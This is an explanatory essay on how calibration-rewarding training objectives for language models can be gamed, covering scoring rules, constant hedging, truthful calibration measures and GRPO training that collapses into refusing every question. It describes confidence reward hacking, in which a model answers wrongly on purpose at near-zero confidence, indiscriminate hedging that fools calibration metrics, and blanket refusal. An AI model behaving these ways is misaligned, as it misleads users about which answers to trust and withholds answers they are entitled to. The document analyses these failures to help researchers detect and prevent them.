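# How objectives that reward calibration can be gamed by indiscriminate hedging, and whether penalties prevent it

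## What are calibration and hedging, and why are models trained for them?

A language model's answers are equally fluent whether or not it had good grounds for them, so researchers want models to report how sure they are. A model's *confidence* is a number c between 0 and 1 that it attaches to an answer, and the model is *calibrated* when, among answers given with confidence c, a fraction c are correct. To *hedge* is to express uncertainty instead of committing to an answer, for example with a low number, a "possibly" or an "I don't know". Developers increasingly train models to be calibrated and to hedge, but some of the training objectives let a model score well by hedging on everything, including questions it would get right almost every time. A model that hedges *indiscriminately* in this way expresses the same or similar uncertainty whatever it knows, which doesn't help users judge which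 answers to trust.

Models are trained for calibration because people act on their answers. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, from MIT EECS, gives the example of a model that claims to be 95 percent sure but is right half the time. Its users get no signal to seek a second opinion, which in medicine or law may matter more than the error itself.

### Scoring a stated confidence

The definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits A. P. Dawid with the strict form, in which it should rain on about a fraction t of the days when a forecaster gives rain a probability t. Similarly, if a model gives 200 answers at confidence 0.7, about 140 should be right.

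The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) computes it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, if a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, and gives 40 at confidence 0.5 and gets 18 right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

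A model can have a low ECE even if its answers are bad. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), points out that a model can be wrong on every question and still have zero calibration error if it gives each answer 0% confidence. A model with a low ECE may also report confidences that fail to distinguish between questions. Suppose the true chance p that an answer is correct is 0.95 on half the questions and 0.25 on the rest. A model that reports 0.95 and 0.25 is calibrated, and so is one that reports 0.6 every time. Only the first has *resolution*, the degree to which stated confidences separate questions with different true chances of success.

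Scores for individual forecasts are older. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that verification schemes tempted weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score meant to remove the temptation. In its present form the *Brier score* is the squared difference between c and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, so lower is better. (Brier's own version summed over both outcomes and came out twice as large.) An answer at confidence 0.8 scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Averaged over the two possibilities, the score is

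p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is zero only when c = p, so reporting c = p gives the best expected score. With p = 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 for reporting 0.8, 0.20 for reporting certainty and 0.25 for reporting 0.5. The other term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the stated confidence. It reflects uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and it falls to zero when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong.

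The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At confidence 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 for a right answer and 1.61 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer reaches 4.61 at confidence 0.99 and grows without limit as confidence nears 1, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*, meaning that only stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, name Brier as the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, and John McCarthy as the first to state the general condition clearly, in 1956. Some reasonable-looking scores fail this condition. If the penalty were the absolute difference between c and the outcome, a forecaster with p = 0.8 would expect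 a penalty of 0.32 for stating 0.8 but only 0.20 for stating 1, and so would learn to exaggerate.

### Training by reward

Scores of this kind can be used to train a model through *reinforcement learning*. The model samples several answers to a question, a program or a second model gives each answer a reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the base algorithm in both *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) and the work of Damani and colleagues, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the average is 0.25, and the update makes the two right answers more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, the reward contributes nothing to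 the update for that question.

Developers often add one or both of two *regularisers*, extra terms that limit how the reward changes the model. The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) penalises the model for moving its output distribution away from that of its starting model. The model then maximises reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the penalty is β times the new log-probability minus the old one. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 and β is 0.1, producing that token reduces the reward by about 0.07. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, unrestrained training may exploit that model's errors. This is a case of *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a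 way the designer did not intend. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent projects that omit the penalty, and Damani and colleagues trained without it.

The *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading probability over many outputs. It equals τ times the entropy, which is zero when one output has all the probability and 0.69 when two outputs share it equally. The bonus is meant to counter entropy collapse, which *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a quick drop in the variety of outputs, with the model settling early on a narrow way of answering. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that applying the bonus evenly across the whole vocabulary often causes excessive exploration.

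### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

The most common reward in this kind of training, and the most common grade on benchmarks, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, and an *abstention*, such as "I don't know", scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining even when the guess is very unlikely to be right, such as a guess at a stranger's birthday (p = 1/365).

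Kalai and colleagues prove in general that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer. The grader accepts at least one response that is not an abstention, and the plausible responses are finite in number, so at least one of them must have a positive chance of earning the point. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is uncertain. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, offers partial credit, though an abstention may still score below a fair answer with factual errors under its rubric. The same incentive exists in training, and Damani and colleagues cite it to explain why models trained on correctness alone tend to become overconfident.

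Kalai and colleagues showed the size of the effect by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question on its own, then again after adding that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
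| o4-mini | best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it made more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini's results also bear on whether its hedging was indiscriminate, because they show that it mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions but got only about 6 points more right, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. Without that instruction, 43% of its answers were correct.

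As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the examiner sets λ = t/(1 − t), which gives 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. Giving t points for an abstention and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. Human exams have long penalized errors, so the proposal is new mostly in stating the penalty openly and in adding such rules to established benchmarks instead of creating new ones about hallucination. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each score higher under some choice of λ. If the question states the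 threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by answering when its confidence is above it and abstaining when it is below, which they call *behavioural calibration*.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether penalizing errors changes which methods look worthwhile. They had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this check lowered every model's accuracy (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro). When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score (from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro). This is good evidence about evaluators' incentives but weaker evidence about deployment, since, as they acknowledge, users rarely attach a threshold to a question. It also doesn't show what happens when the same penalty is used as a training reward.

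### Forms of hedging

Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, distinguish two senses of the word. In the dictionary sense, to hedge is to avoid a definite commitment. The meteorologists Murphy and Epstein used it differently in 1967, counting as hedging any forecast that differs from the forecaster's own judgement. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 50% and says 50% hedges only in the dictionary sense, and is right to do so. Someone who believes 50% but says 20% to get a better score hedges in Murphy and Epstein's sense. A model that gives a probability of 0.6 for everything hedges only in the dictionary sense when 0.6 is its own estimate, and in Murphy and Epstein's sense when it is not.

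A model can express doubt in at least four ways, and each causes the user a different problem when the model applies it to everything. If every answer comes with the same numerical confidence, the user can't tell which ones to check. A doctor who double-checks every answer below 0.7 will check all of them or none. Verbal qualifiers can make answers less informative. "Sometime in autumn" is a safer answer than "September 30", but it is little use to a person who needs the day, and a reader who sees "may" in every sentence stops learning anything from it. Qualifiers are also hard to grade. Kalai and colleagues classify answers as correct, incorrect or abstained, which leaves no category for "I would guess".

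Blanket abstention reduces *coverage*, the share of questions a model answers, to zero, but the user can at least see that the model hasn't answered and look elsewhere. A spread-out output distribution is the least visible of the four, because any single answer drawn from it can sound as firm as any other, and users can notice the uncertainty only if they ask again and get a different answer. Variety is useful when someone asks for story ideas, but on a question with one right answer, a model that lowers its probability of giving that answer from 90% to 50% will be wrong half the time.

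### Highest score or training drift

When a model learns to hedge on everything, people tend to say it has reached a degenerate optimum. The term covers two situations that need different fixes.

If the reward is the Brier score alone, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, a model can get the highest expected score by giving deliberately wrong answers with confidence near 0. On a question where the model's best answer has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct, honestly reporting that confidence earns −p(1 − p) = −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns almost 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. The scoring rule is still proper, but that only guarantees that honest reporting scores best for a given p. Unlike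 a weather forecaster, who cannot choose the chance of rain, a language model chooses p when it chooses its answer. More or better training on this reward only brings the model closer to the failure, so the designer has to change the reward.

In the other situation, a better behaviour exists but training does not reach it. Suppose the error penalty is λ = 3 and a model's answers have p = 0.95 on a tenth of the questions and p = 0.2 on the rest. Answering everything scores −1.90 per question on average, and abstaining on everything scores 0. The optimum is to answer only the easy tenth, which scores 0.08. But abstaining on everything achieves 96% of that improvement over answering everything, and it doesn't require the model to tell easy questions from hard ones. Once every sampled response is an abstention, all the rewards in a group are equal, and a method like GRPO has no signal that would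 make the model start answering again. Universal abstention is then an *attractor*, a state that training drifts into and stays in although another state scores higher on the objective.

Real models can start out scoring worse than if they always abstained. When Kalai and colleagues set the stated penalty at 3 or 9, all four frontier models scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them. It would not have beaten a model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. In this case the reward can stay as it is, and the remedies to try during training are a different starting model, more exploration, or a penalty that starts small and grows.

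The two failures can look identical from the outside. To tell them apart, one has to calculate the useless behaviour's expected score and compare it with the best score the model could attain.

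## Can a forecaster who always hedges look perfectly calibrated?

A constant forecast is perfectly calibrated if it equals the average frequency of the events, as in the earlier example of a model that reports 0.6 every time. Meteorologists call this forecast *climatology*, and a forecaster who issues it is the *base-rate forecaster*. We assume here that the answers are fixed, so the model chooses only the confidences and can't answer wrongly on purpose.

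### One example, two calibrated models

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of 50 easy questions correctly and a 0.3 chance on each of 50 hard ones, and it gets 45 of the easy questions and 15 of the hard ones right. Its ECE is 0 if it reports 0.6 on every question, and also if it reports 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.3 on the hard ones. But the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while the honest forecast averages 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.21 on the hard ones, for an overall score of 0.15.

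A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 accounts for the gap of 0.09. Group the N answers by stated confidence. Let n be the number of answers in a group, c their stated confidence, o the fraction of them that are right, and ō the fraction right overall. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

reliability = the sum over groups of (n/N)(c − o)²,

resolution = the sum over groups of (n/N)(o − ō)²,

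uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, and it is 0 for both models. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both. The constant forecast puts all the answers in one group, whose accuracy is the overall accuracy, so its resolution is 0. The honest forecast makes two groups whose accuracies each differ from the average by 0.3, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09, which accounts for the whole gap between the two scores.

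Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that makes the meaning of resolution clearer. The derivation replaces each stated confidence with the fraction of answers in its group that were right. Resolution is the amount by which this corrected forecast beats the base-rate forecast. It therefore measures how much better a model does than a constant hedge once its miscalibration is corrected.

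Published evaluations often leave this quantity out. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes "mean replacement recalibration", a trivial procedure that replaces a classifier's confidences with an average and leaves its predictions alone. Accuracy stays the same and calibration looks excellent, so readers can't detect the trick from accuracy and calibration error alone. The early studies it cites on language models' calibration in question answering reported only those two numbers. Expected calibration error (ECE) can also rank useful methods badly. In the experiments of *JUCAL* (2026), a method that calibrates several models before pooling them came second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on ECE.

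Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a forecaster who always hedges can pass the usual calibration check. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around a mean that changed every time. An ideal forecaster knew the current mean. A climatological forecaster ignored it and always issued the same wider distribution, with variance 2. The check records how much of the forecast distribution lay below each outcome, and these fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They did for both forecasters, although the climatological forecaster's 90% intervals were about 4.7 units wide and the ideal forecaster's only 3.3. Two forecasters with deliberate biases also passed.

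They concluded that forecasters should maximise *sharpness*, the concentration of their forecasts, "subject to calibration". The condition is essential because a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 is maximally sharp but may be badly wrong. For yes-or-no events, the variance of a calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities equals its resolution, so among calibrated forecasters, the one whose probabilities vary most has the best Brier score.

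### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, without even knowing the base rate. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple procedure for this. The forecaster uses only a grid of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each value, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number there should have been. If some value has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise there are two neighbouring values, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and the forecaster picks between them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their gaps.

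For example, suppose it has rained on two more days than it should have among those forecast at 0.4, and on one fewer among those forecast at 0.5. The forecaster then says 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. If it rains, saying 0.4 worsens the forecaster's record and saying 0.5 improves it. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The two effects nearly cancel on average, so the record hardly deteriorates whether or not it rains. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the procedure repairs the past record and predicts nothing. Their term *forecast-hedging* uses "hedge" in the financial sense of offsetting a risk.

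The random choice is necessary because any fixed rule fails if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who always says 50% also fails if it rains every day. The procedure also requires feedback on the outcome after each forecast, which a deployed language model seldom gets. For such models the constant hedge is the more realistic danger, because training on graded answers is enough for a model to learn its average accuracy.

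Foster and Hart (2022) conclude in *Calibeating* that experts should be tested by Brier score and not by calibration alone. They imagine weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100% before rain and 0% before sun, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster who says 75% before rain and 25% before sun is miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the constant hedge.

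The third forecaster's fault is also easy to repair. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather. Nobody can do the same for the forecaster who says 50% every day, because those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. A miscalibrated model that separates its good answers from its bad ones is therefore a better starting point for a developer than a calibrated model that doesn't.

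### Why hedging can pay even under refined measures

The constant hedge has so far only tied with the honest model on calibration, but on a finite sample it tends to have a lower calibration error. If the outcomes in the example of 100 questions are random, the honest model has an expected ECE of about 0.042 and the constant forecast about 0.031. This is because the constant forecast puts all the answers in one group, where more correct answers than expected on the easy questions can offset fewer than expected on the hard ones. The honest model's two groups prevent that offsetting.

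Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an extreme example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. The true chances are all different and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is computed without bins, so only events with identical forecasts are grouped together. An honest forecaster never repeats a forecast, so each group holds a single event, whose frequency is 0 or 1, and the ECE is at least 1/3 however large the sample. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They also prove that, for all the calibration measures known at the time, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. A developer who trains a model to lower such a measure on batches of questions is therefore rewarding it for moving its confidences towards their average.

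A measure is *truthful* if reporting the true chances gives the lowest expected error. Forecasting events in sequence offers extra ways to gain by misreporting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a block of coin flips, then a block of events that certainly won't happen, then a block that certainly will. An honest forecaster has a small error from the coin flips. A strategic one keeps saying 1/2 on some of the certain events until exactly half of the events with that forecast have happened, and ends with an ECE of 0. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) proposed scoring a random subset of the events, which removes most of the benefit of this strategy.

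In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) found that *U-Calibration*, a measure meant to protect people who act on forecasts, creates an incentive to hedge that random subsets don't remove. U-Calibration error is the largest amount, over all bounded proper scores, by which the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of the best constant forecast. Their smallest example has two events with outcomes (0, 1) and forecasts (0, 3/4). Under the Brier score, these forecasts lose 1/16 in total, while the best constant forecast, 1/2, loses 1/2. No constant forecast does better than (0, 3/4) under any proper score, so the U-Calibration error is 0. It stays 0 however often the pair repeats, although the second forecast is too low by 1/4 each time. The forecaster separates the events so well that it is far ahead of any constant forecast, and it can lose part of that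 lead by hedging without increasing its U-Calibration error.

When outcomes are random, hedging can reduce calibration error. If half of T events have a true chance of 1/5 and the other half 4/5, honest forecasts have an error that grows like the square root of T, while hedged forecasts of 2/5 and 3/5 have an expected error that is exponentially small in T.

For example, someone who carries an umbrella only when the stated chance of rain is above 21% will leave it at home on 100 days with an honest forecast of 20%. If it rains on 25 of those days, always carrying it would have been better, and that regret counts against the forecaster. If the forecaster had said 40%, the person would have carried the umbrella every day with no regret. Someone with a threshold just above 40% would have regrets only if it rained on more than 40 of the 100 days, which is extremely unlikely.

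Hedging does harm a person with a threshold of 30%, who now carries an umbrella on days when it isn't worth the trouble. U-Calibration doesn't count this loss because its benchmark is a fixed rule, and "always carry it" does no better than following the hedged forecasts. The Brier score does reflect the loss, rising from 0.16 to 0.20.

Qiao and Zhao's remedy, *step calibration*, adds up the differences between outcomes and forecasts for all forecasts at or below a cut-off, then takes the largest absolute total across all possible cut-offs. In the example with forecasts (0, 3/4), this total grows by 1/4 with every repetition, so the hedge is now penalized. If the measure is also averaged over random subsets of the events, and the events' chances are fixed in advance, an honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the best attainable. The guarantee is slightly weaker when the chances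 depend on earlier outcomes but contain some noise.

They prove that, without the noise, any measure that protects every decision-maker and gives a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for fair coins leaves a large reward for dishonesty. The proof uses events whose chances move by tiny amounts around 1/2 after each outcome. The honest forecaster's error on these events grows in proportion to T, while a constant forecast of 1/2 has a far lower error.

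Exact truthfulness is possible when all the forecasts are scored together as a batch. Hartline and colleagues' *averaged two-bin error* splits the forecasts at a random cut-off, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums, and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. It then averages the result over all cut-offs. Its expected value is a term that is zero for honest forecasts plus a noise term that the forecaster can't influence. For forecasts made in sequence, Gokul and colleagues prove that no error measure can be exactly truthful and also meet two basic requirements, that the error vanishes for calibrated forecasters as the sample grows and that it doesn't vanish for miscalibrated ones. They get extremely close to truthfulness by adding a small squared-error term, which is in effect a small amount of Brier score.

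*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when it is applied directly to the reported confidence of a model that chooses among many answers.

None of these repairs gives a constant hedge a bad score. On the 100 questions, the averaged two-bin error has an expected value of 0.0015 for both the honest model and the model that always predicts 0.6. If the questions are drawn at random from an even mix of easy and hard ones, the constant forecast does slightly worse, at 0.0024, but both models' errors approach zero as the number of questions grows. A calibration measure must give calibrated forecasters a vanishing error, and the base-rate forecaster is calibrated. Truthfulness removes the reward for hedging, but only a score that includes resolution penalises hedging on large samples.

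### What proper scores reward

Under the Brier score, the best constant forecast is the average of p. Its expected penalty is higher than that of honest reporting by the variance of p, which is 0.09 in the example and zero only if every question has the same chance of success. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with expected penalties of 0.67 for the constant 0.6 and 0.47 for the true chances. Siegert credits Jochen Bröcker with the general result that every proper score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

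All this assumes that the model can tell which questions are easy. If it can't, 0.6 is its honest estimate for each question, and no scoring rule could elicit anything more informative. If it can tell only some of the time, the gain from varying its forecasts shrinks quickly as its accuracy falls. Suppose the model identifies the type of question correctly with probability a. Its best forecasts then beat the constant forecast by 0.09 × (2a − 1)². At a = 0.8 it should report 0.78 and 0.42, which gains 0.032. At a = 0.6 it should report 0.66 and 0.54, which gains only 0.004. A proper score never favours the constant hedge over these forecasts, but when the model can barely distinguish easy questions from hard ones, the advantage is so small that random variation in sampled answers may hide it during training.

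The shape of the score matters as much as the intention behind it. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B with rewards for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a change small enough to be chance. To discourage inflated confidence, Sahoo suggests adding the term −|c − outcome| to the reward, but did not test it. It is the absolute-difference penalty under which the forecaster with p = 0.8 did best by claiming certainty. For any p, its expected value is

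−[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c] = −p − (1 − 2p)c.

This is linear in c, so the best report is always at an end of the scale. If p is above 0.5, the model should claim certainty. If p is below 0.5, it should report 0, or as close as the format allows. At exactly 0.5, every report earns the same.

In the example, the expected penalty is 0.48 for always saying 0.6, 0.30 for giving the true chances, and 0.20 for saying 1 on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones. The term therefore penalizes the constant hedge, but the last strategy scores best despite having an ECE of 0.2. On every question that the model is more likely than not to get right, the term rewards the inflated confidence that Sahoo wants to prevent. Squaring the difference would fix this by turning the term into the Brier score, though adding other terms to a proper score can bring back similar distortions.

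### Measurements that expose a constant hedge

The simplest test is to compare a model's Brier score with ō(1 − ō), the score of a forecaster who always states the overall accuracy ō. In the example this baseline is 0.24. The honest model's score is 37.5% lower, while a model that always outputs 0.6 only matches the baseline. A model that scores worse than the baseline would improve its score by always outputting its average accuracy.

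Siegert argues that the overall average is often too weak a baseline. For forecasts of European summer temperatures, resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against climatology, but only 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. For a language model, the equivalent baseline would be its average accuracy in each subject. A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every history answer and 0.3 to every mathematics answer beats the overall average, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which mathematics answers to check.

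Comparing whole Brier scores is safer than relying on an estimate of resolution alone. If a model adds meaningless decimals to a constant hedge (0.6013, 0.5987), every answer forms its own group, and each group's accuracy is 0 or 1. Murphy's formula then gives the model the highest possible resolution, 0.24, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Using coarser groups avoids this problem, as does using the Brier score itself, which the added decimals barely change.

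A second measurement is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which make 2,400 right-wrong pairs. With honest confidences, 1,575 pairs are in the correct order, 750 are tied and 75 are reversed, so the AUROC is 0.81. With a constant confidence, all the pairs are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

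| Confidence on easy / hard questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 / 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it gives the honest model the same score as one that outputs only 0.61 and 0.59. The second model is hedging almost uniformly, and its Brier score is barely below the baseline, so an evaluation needs both AUROC and the Brier score.

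A *risk-coverage curve* presents the same information in a more practical form. It plots the error rate among the most confident answers against coverage, the fraction of answers kept. The honest model has an error rate of 10% at half coverage, 32.5% at 80% and 40% when it answers everything. The constant hedge has a flat curve at 40%, provided that the evaluator breaks ties at random. If the easy questions come first in the file and the program keeps their order, a constant hedge will look informative. The model that outputs 0.61 and 0.59 has the same curve as the honest one. A developer who can set a cut-off between the two values could use this model as effectively as the honest one, but a user who reads 0.59 as a probability would trust answers that are wrong 70% of the time.

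## Why can a reward for saying "I don't know" end in refusing everything?

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is (1 + λ)p − λ, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when p > λ/(1 + λ). This cut-off is called Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. At λ = 4.5, it is about 0.82.

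If some questions clear the threshold, an ideal agent would not refuse everything. Suppose λ = 4.5 and p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half. On average, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The average score per question is −1.475 for answering everything, 0 for refusing everything, and 0.225 for answering only the easy half. But a model that learns by small steps may settle on refusing everything, as in the earlier example with λ = 3. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens and why the usual regularisers don't prevent it.

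### How the gate closes

Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and refusing as a gate that opens with probability s. Training acts on the gate's log-odds v, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A small change in v changes s by s(1 − s) times as much. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, and about 0.0001 at one time in ten thousand. It multiplies the whole gradient of the expected reward:

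reward gradient = s(1 − s) × [(1 + λ)p − λ].

The less often the model answers, the less the reward can change its behavior in either direction, because only sampled answers show whether answering earns more reward than saying "I don't know".

A developer might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back towards its starting behaviour. Its contribution is

KL gradient = −β × s(1 − s) × (v − v₀),

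where v₀ is the starting model's log-odds. The pull grows with the distance from the start, but the same factor shrinks it. Suppose a model started by answering 88% of questions (v₀ ≈ 2.0) and now answers one in a thousand (v ≈ −6.9), with β = 0.01. On the mixture above, the reward pushes the gate shut with a strength of 1.475 × 0.001, and the penalty pulls it open with a strength of 0.089 × 0.001, which is about 17 times too weak.

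The penalty is also very small for total refusal. It averages log-probability ratios over the trained model's own outputs, so if the model only refuses, the average leaves out the answers it no longer gives, even though their probability has fallen so far. In the example, refusing everything adds a penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question, and avoids the 1.3 points that the starting model was losing. Che and colleagues estimate from public leaderboard results that for a model that starts by answering 88% of questions, β would have to exceed 0.116 before total refusal scored worse than the starting point. They put typical values of β between 0.001 and 0.05.

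An entropy bonus fails in the same way. It pushes a nearly closed gate open with strength τ|v| × s(1 − s), so the push fades along with the reward. Either regulariser eventually stops the fall in the answer rate, but in one of their calculations, with β = 0.01, the model by then answers only about once in ten trillion times.

Reversing the KL divergence makes it average over the starting model's outputs, which still include answers, so the penalty grows without limit as those answers become improbable. Its pull tends to β × 0.88 instead of zero, and the answer rate in the example would stop falling at about 0.6%. That is still close to total refusal, but it leaves some answers to learn from. A penalty on parameter changes also keeps its strength. In simulations, it brought coverage to 0.468, against an optimum of 0.469, when the model had a good internal signal of which questions it could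 answer, but coverage stayed at zero when the signal was weak.

In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse into refusing everything requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, meaning that average accuracy is below Chow's threshold. Refusal must be a separate action that the model samples during training. And the questions must share a gate with a limited range, so that training updates from the hard questions also close it on the easy ones.

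The model ends up refusing everything only if the questions share a gate. If every question had its own v, training would settle at v₀ + [(1 + λ)p − λ]/β. With β = 0.01, that is about 47 on the easy questions and −338 on the hard ones, so the model would answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. With a shared gate, the hard questions quickly lower an offset common to all questions, while the part that separates easy questions from hard ones grows only with the logarithm of training time. The model can therefore escape from total refusal, but perhaps long after the training budget has run out.

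The first condition is common. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that uses λ = 1, launched in 2025 with results for more than 36 frontier models, only three of which scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer that at least 33 of the models would start drifting towards refusal under such a reward, assuming each model refuses below a sharp confidence cut-off.

A developer who watches only the average reward will see steady improvement as the gate closes. The reward starts negative and rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. A reward that levels off at exactly what a refusal earns should raise suspicion, and tracking coverage on questions that the model is known to answer well would show whether it has started refusing everything.

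### Group normalisation can erase the penalty

The standard version of GRPO scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight responses contains seven refusals and one wrong answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 4.5. The average reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer gets a normalised score of −2.65. It gets the same score with λ = 1 or λ = 9, because changing the penalty scales the difference from the average and the standard deviation equally. A correct answer among seven refusals gets +2.65.

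When answers are this rare, every λ therefore acts like λ = 1, and training favours answering whenever p exceeds one half. Raising λ to make the model more careful then has no effect. For example, when p = 0.7 and λ = 4.5, the model should refuse, and training lowers its answer rate while answers are common. Once a group contains fewer than about one answer on average, training pushes the rate back up. The rate settles near one divided by the group size, whatever the penalty.

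Che and colleagues tested this by training a four-parameter gate on a fixed signal from a language model. Below the point where answers become rare, changing λ made no difference. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, that point moved by a factor of 3.79, compared with a predicted factor of about 4.

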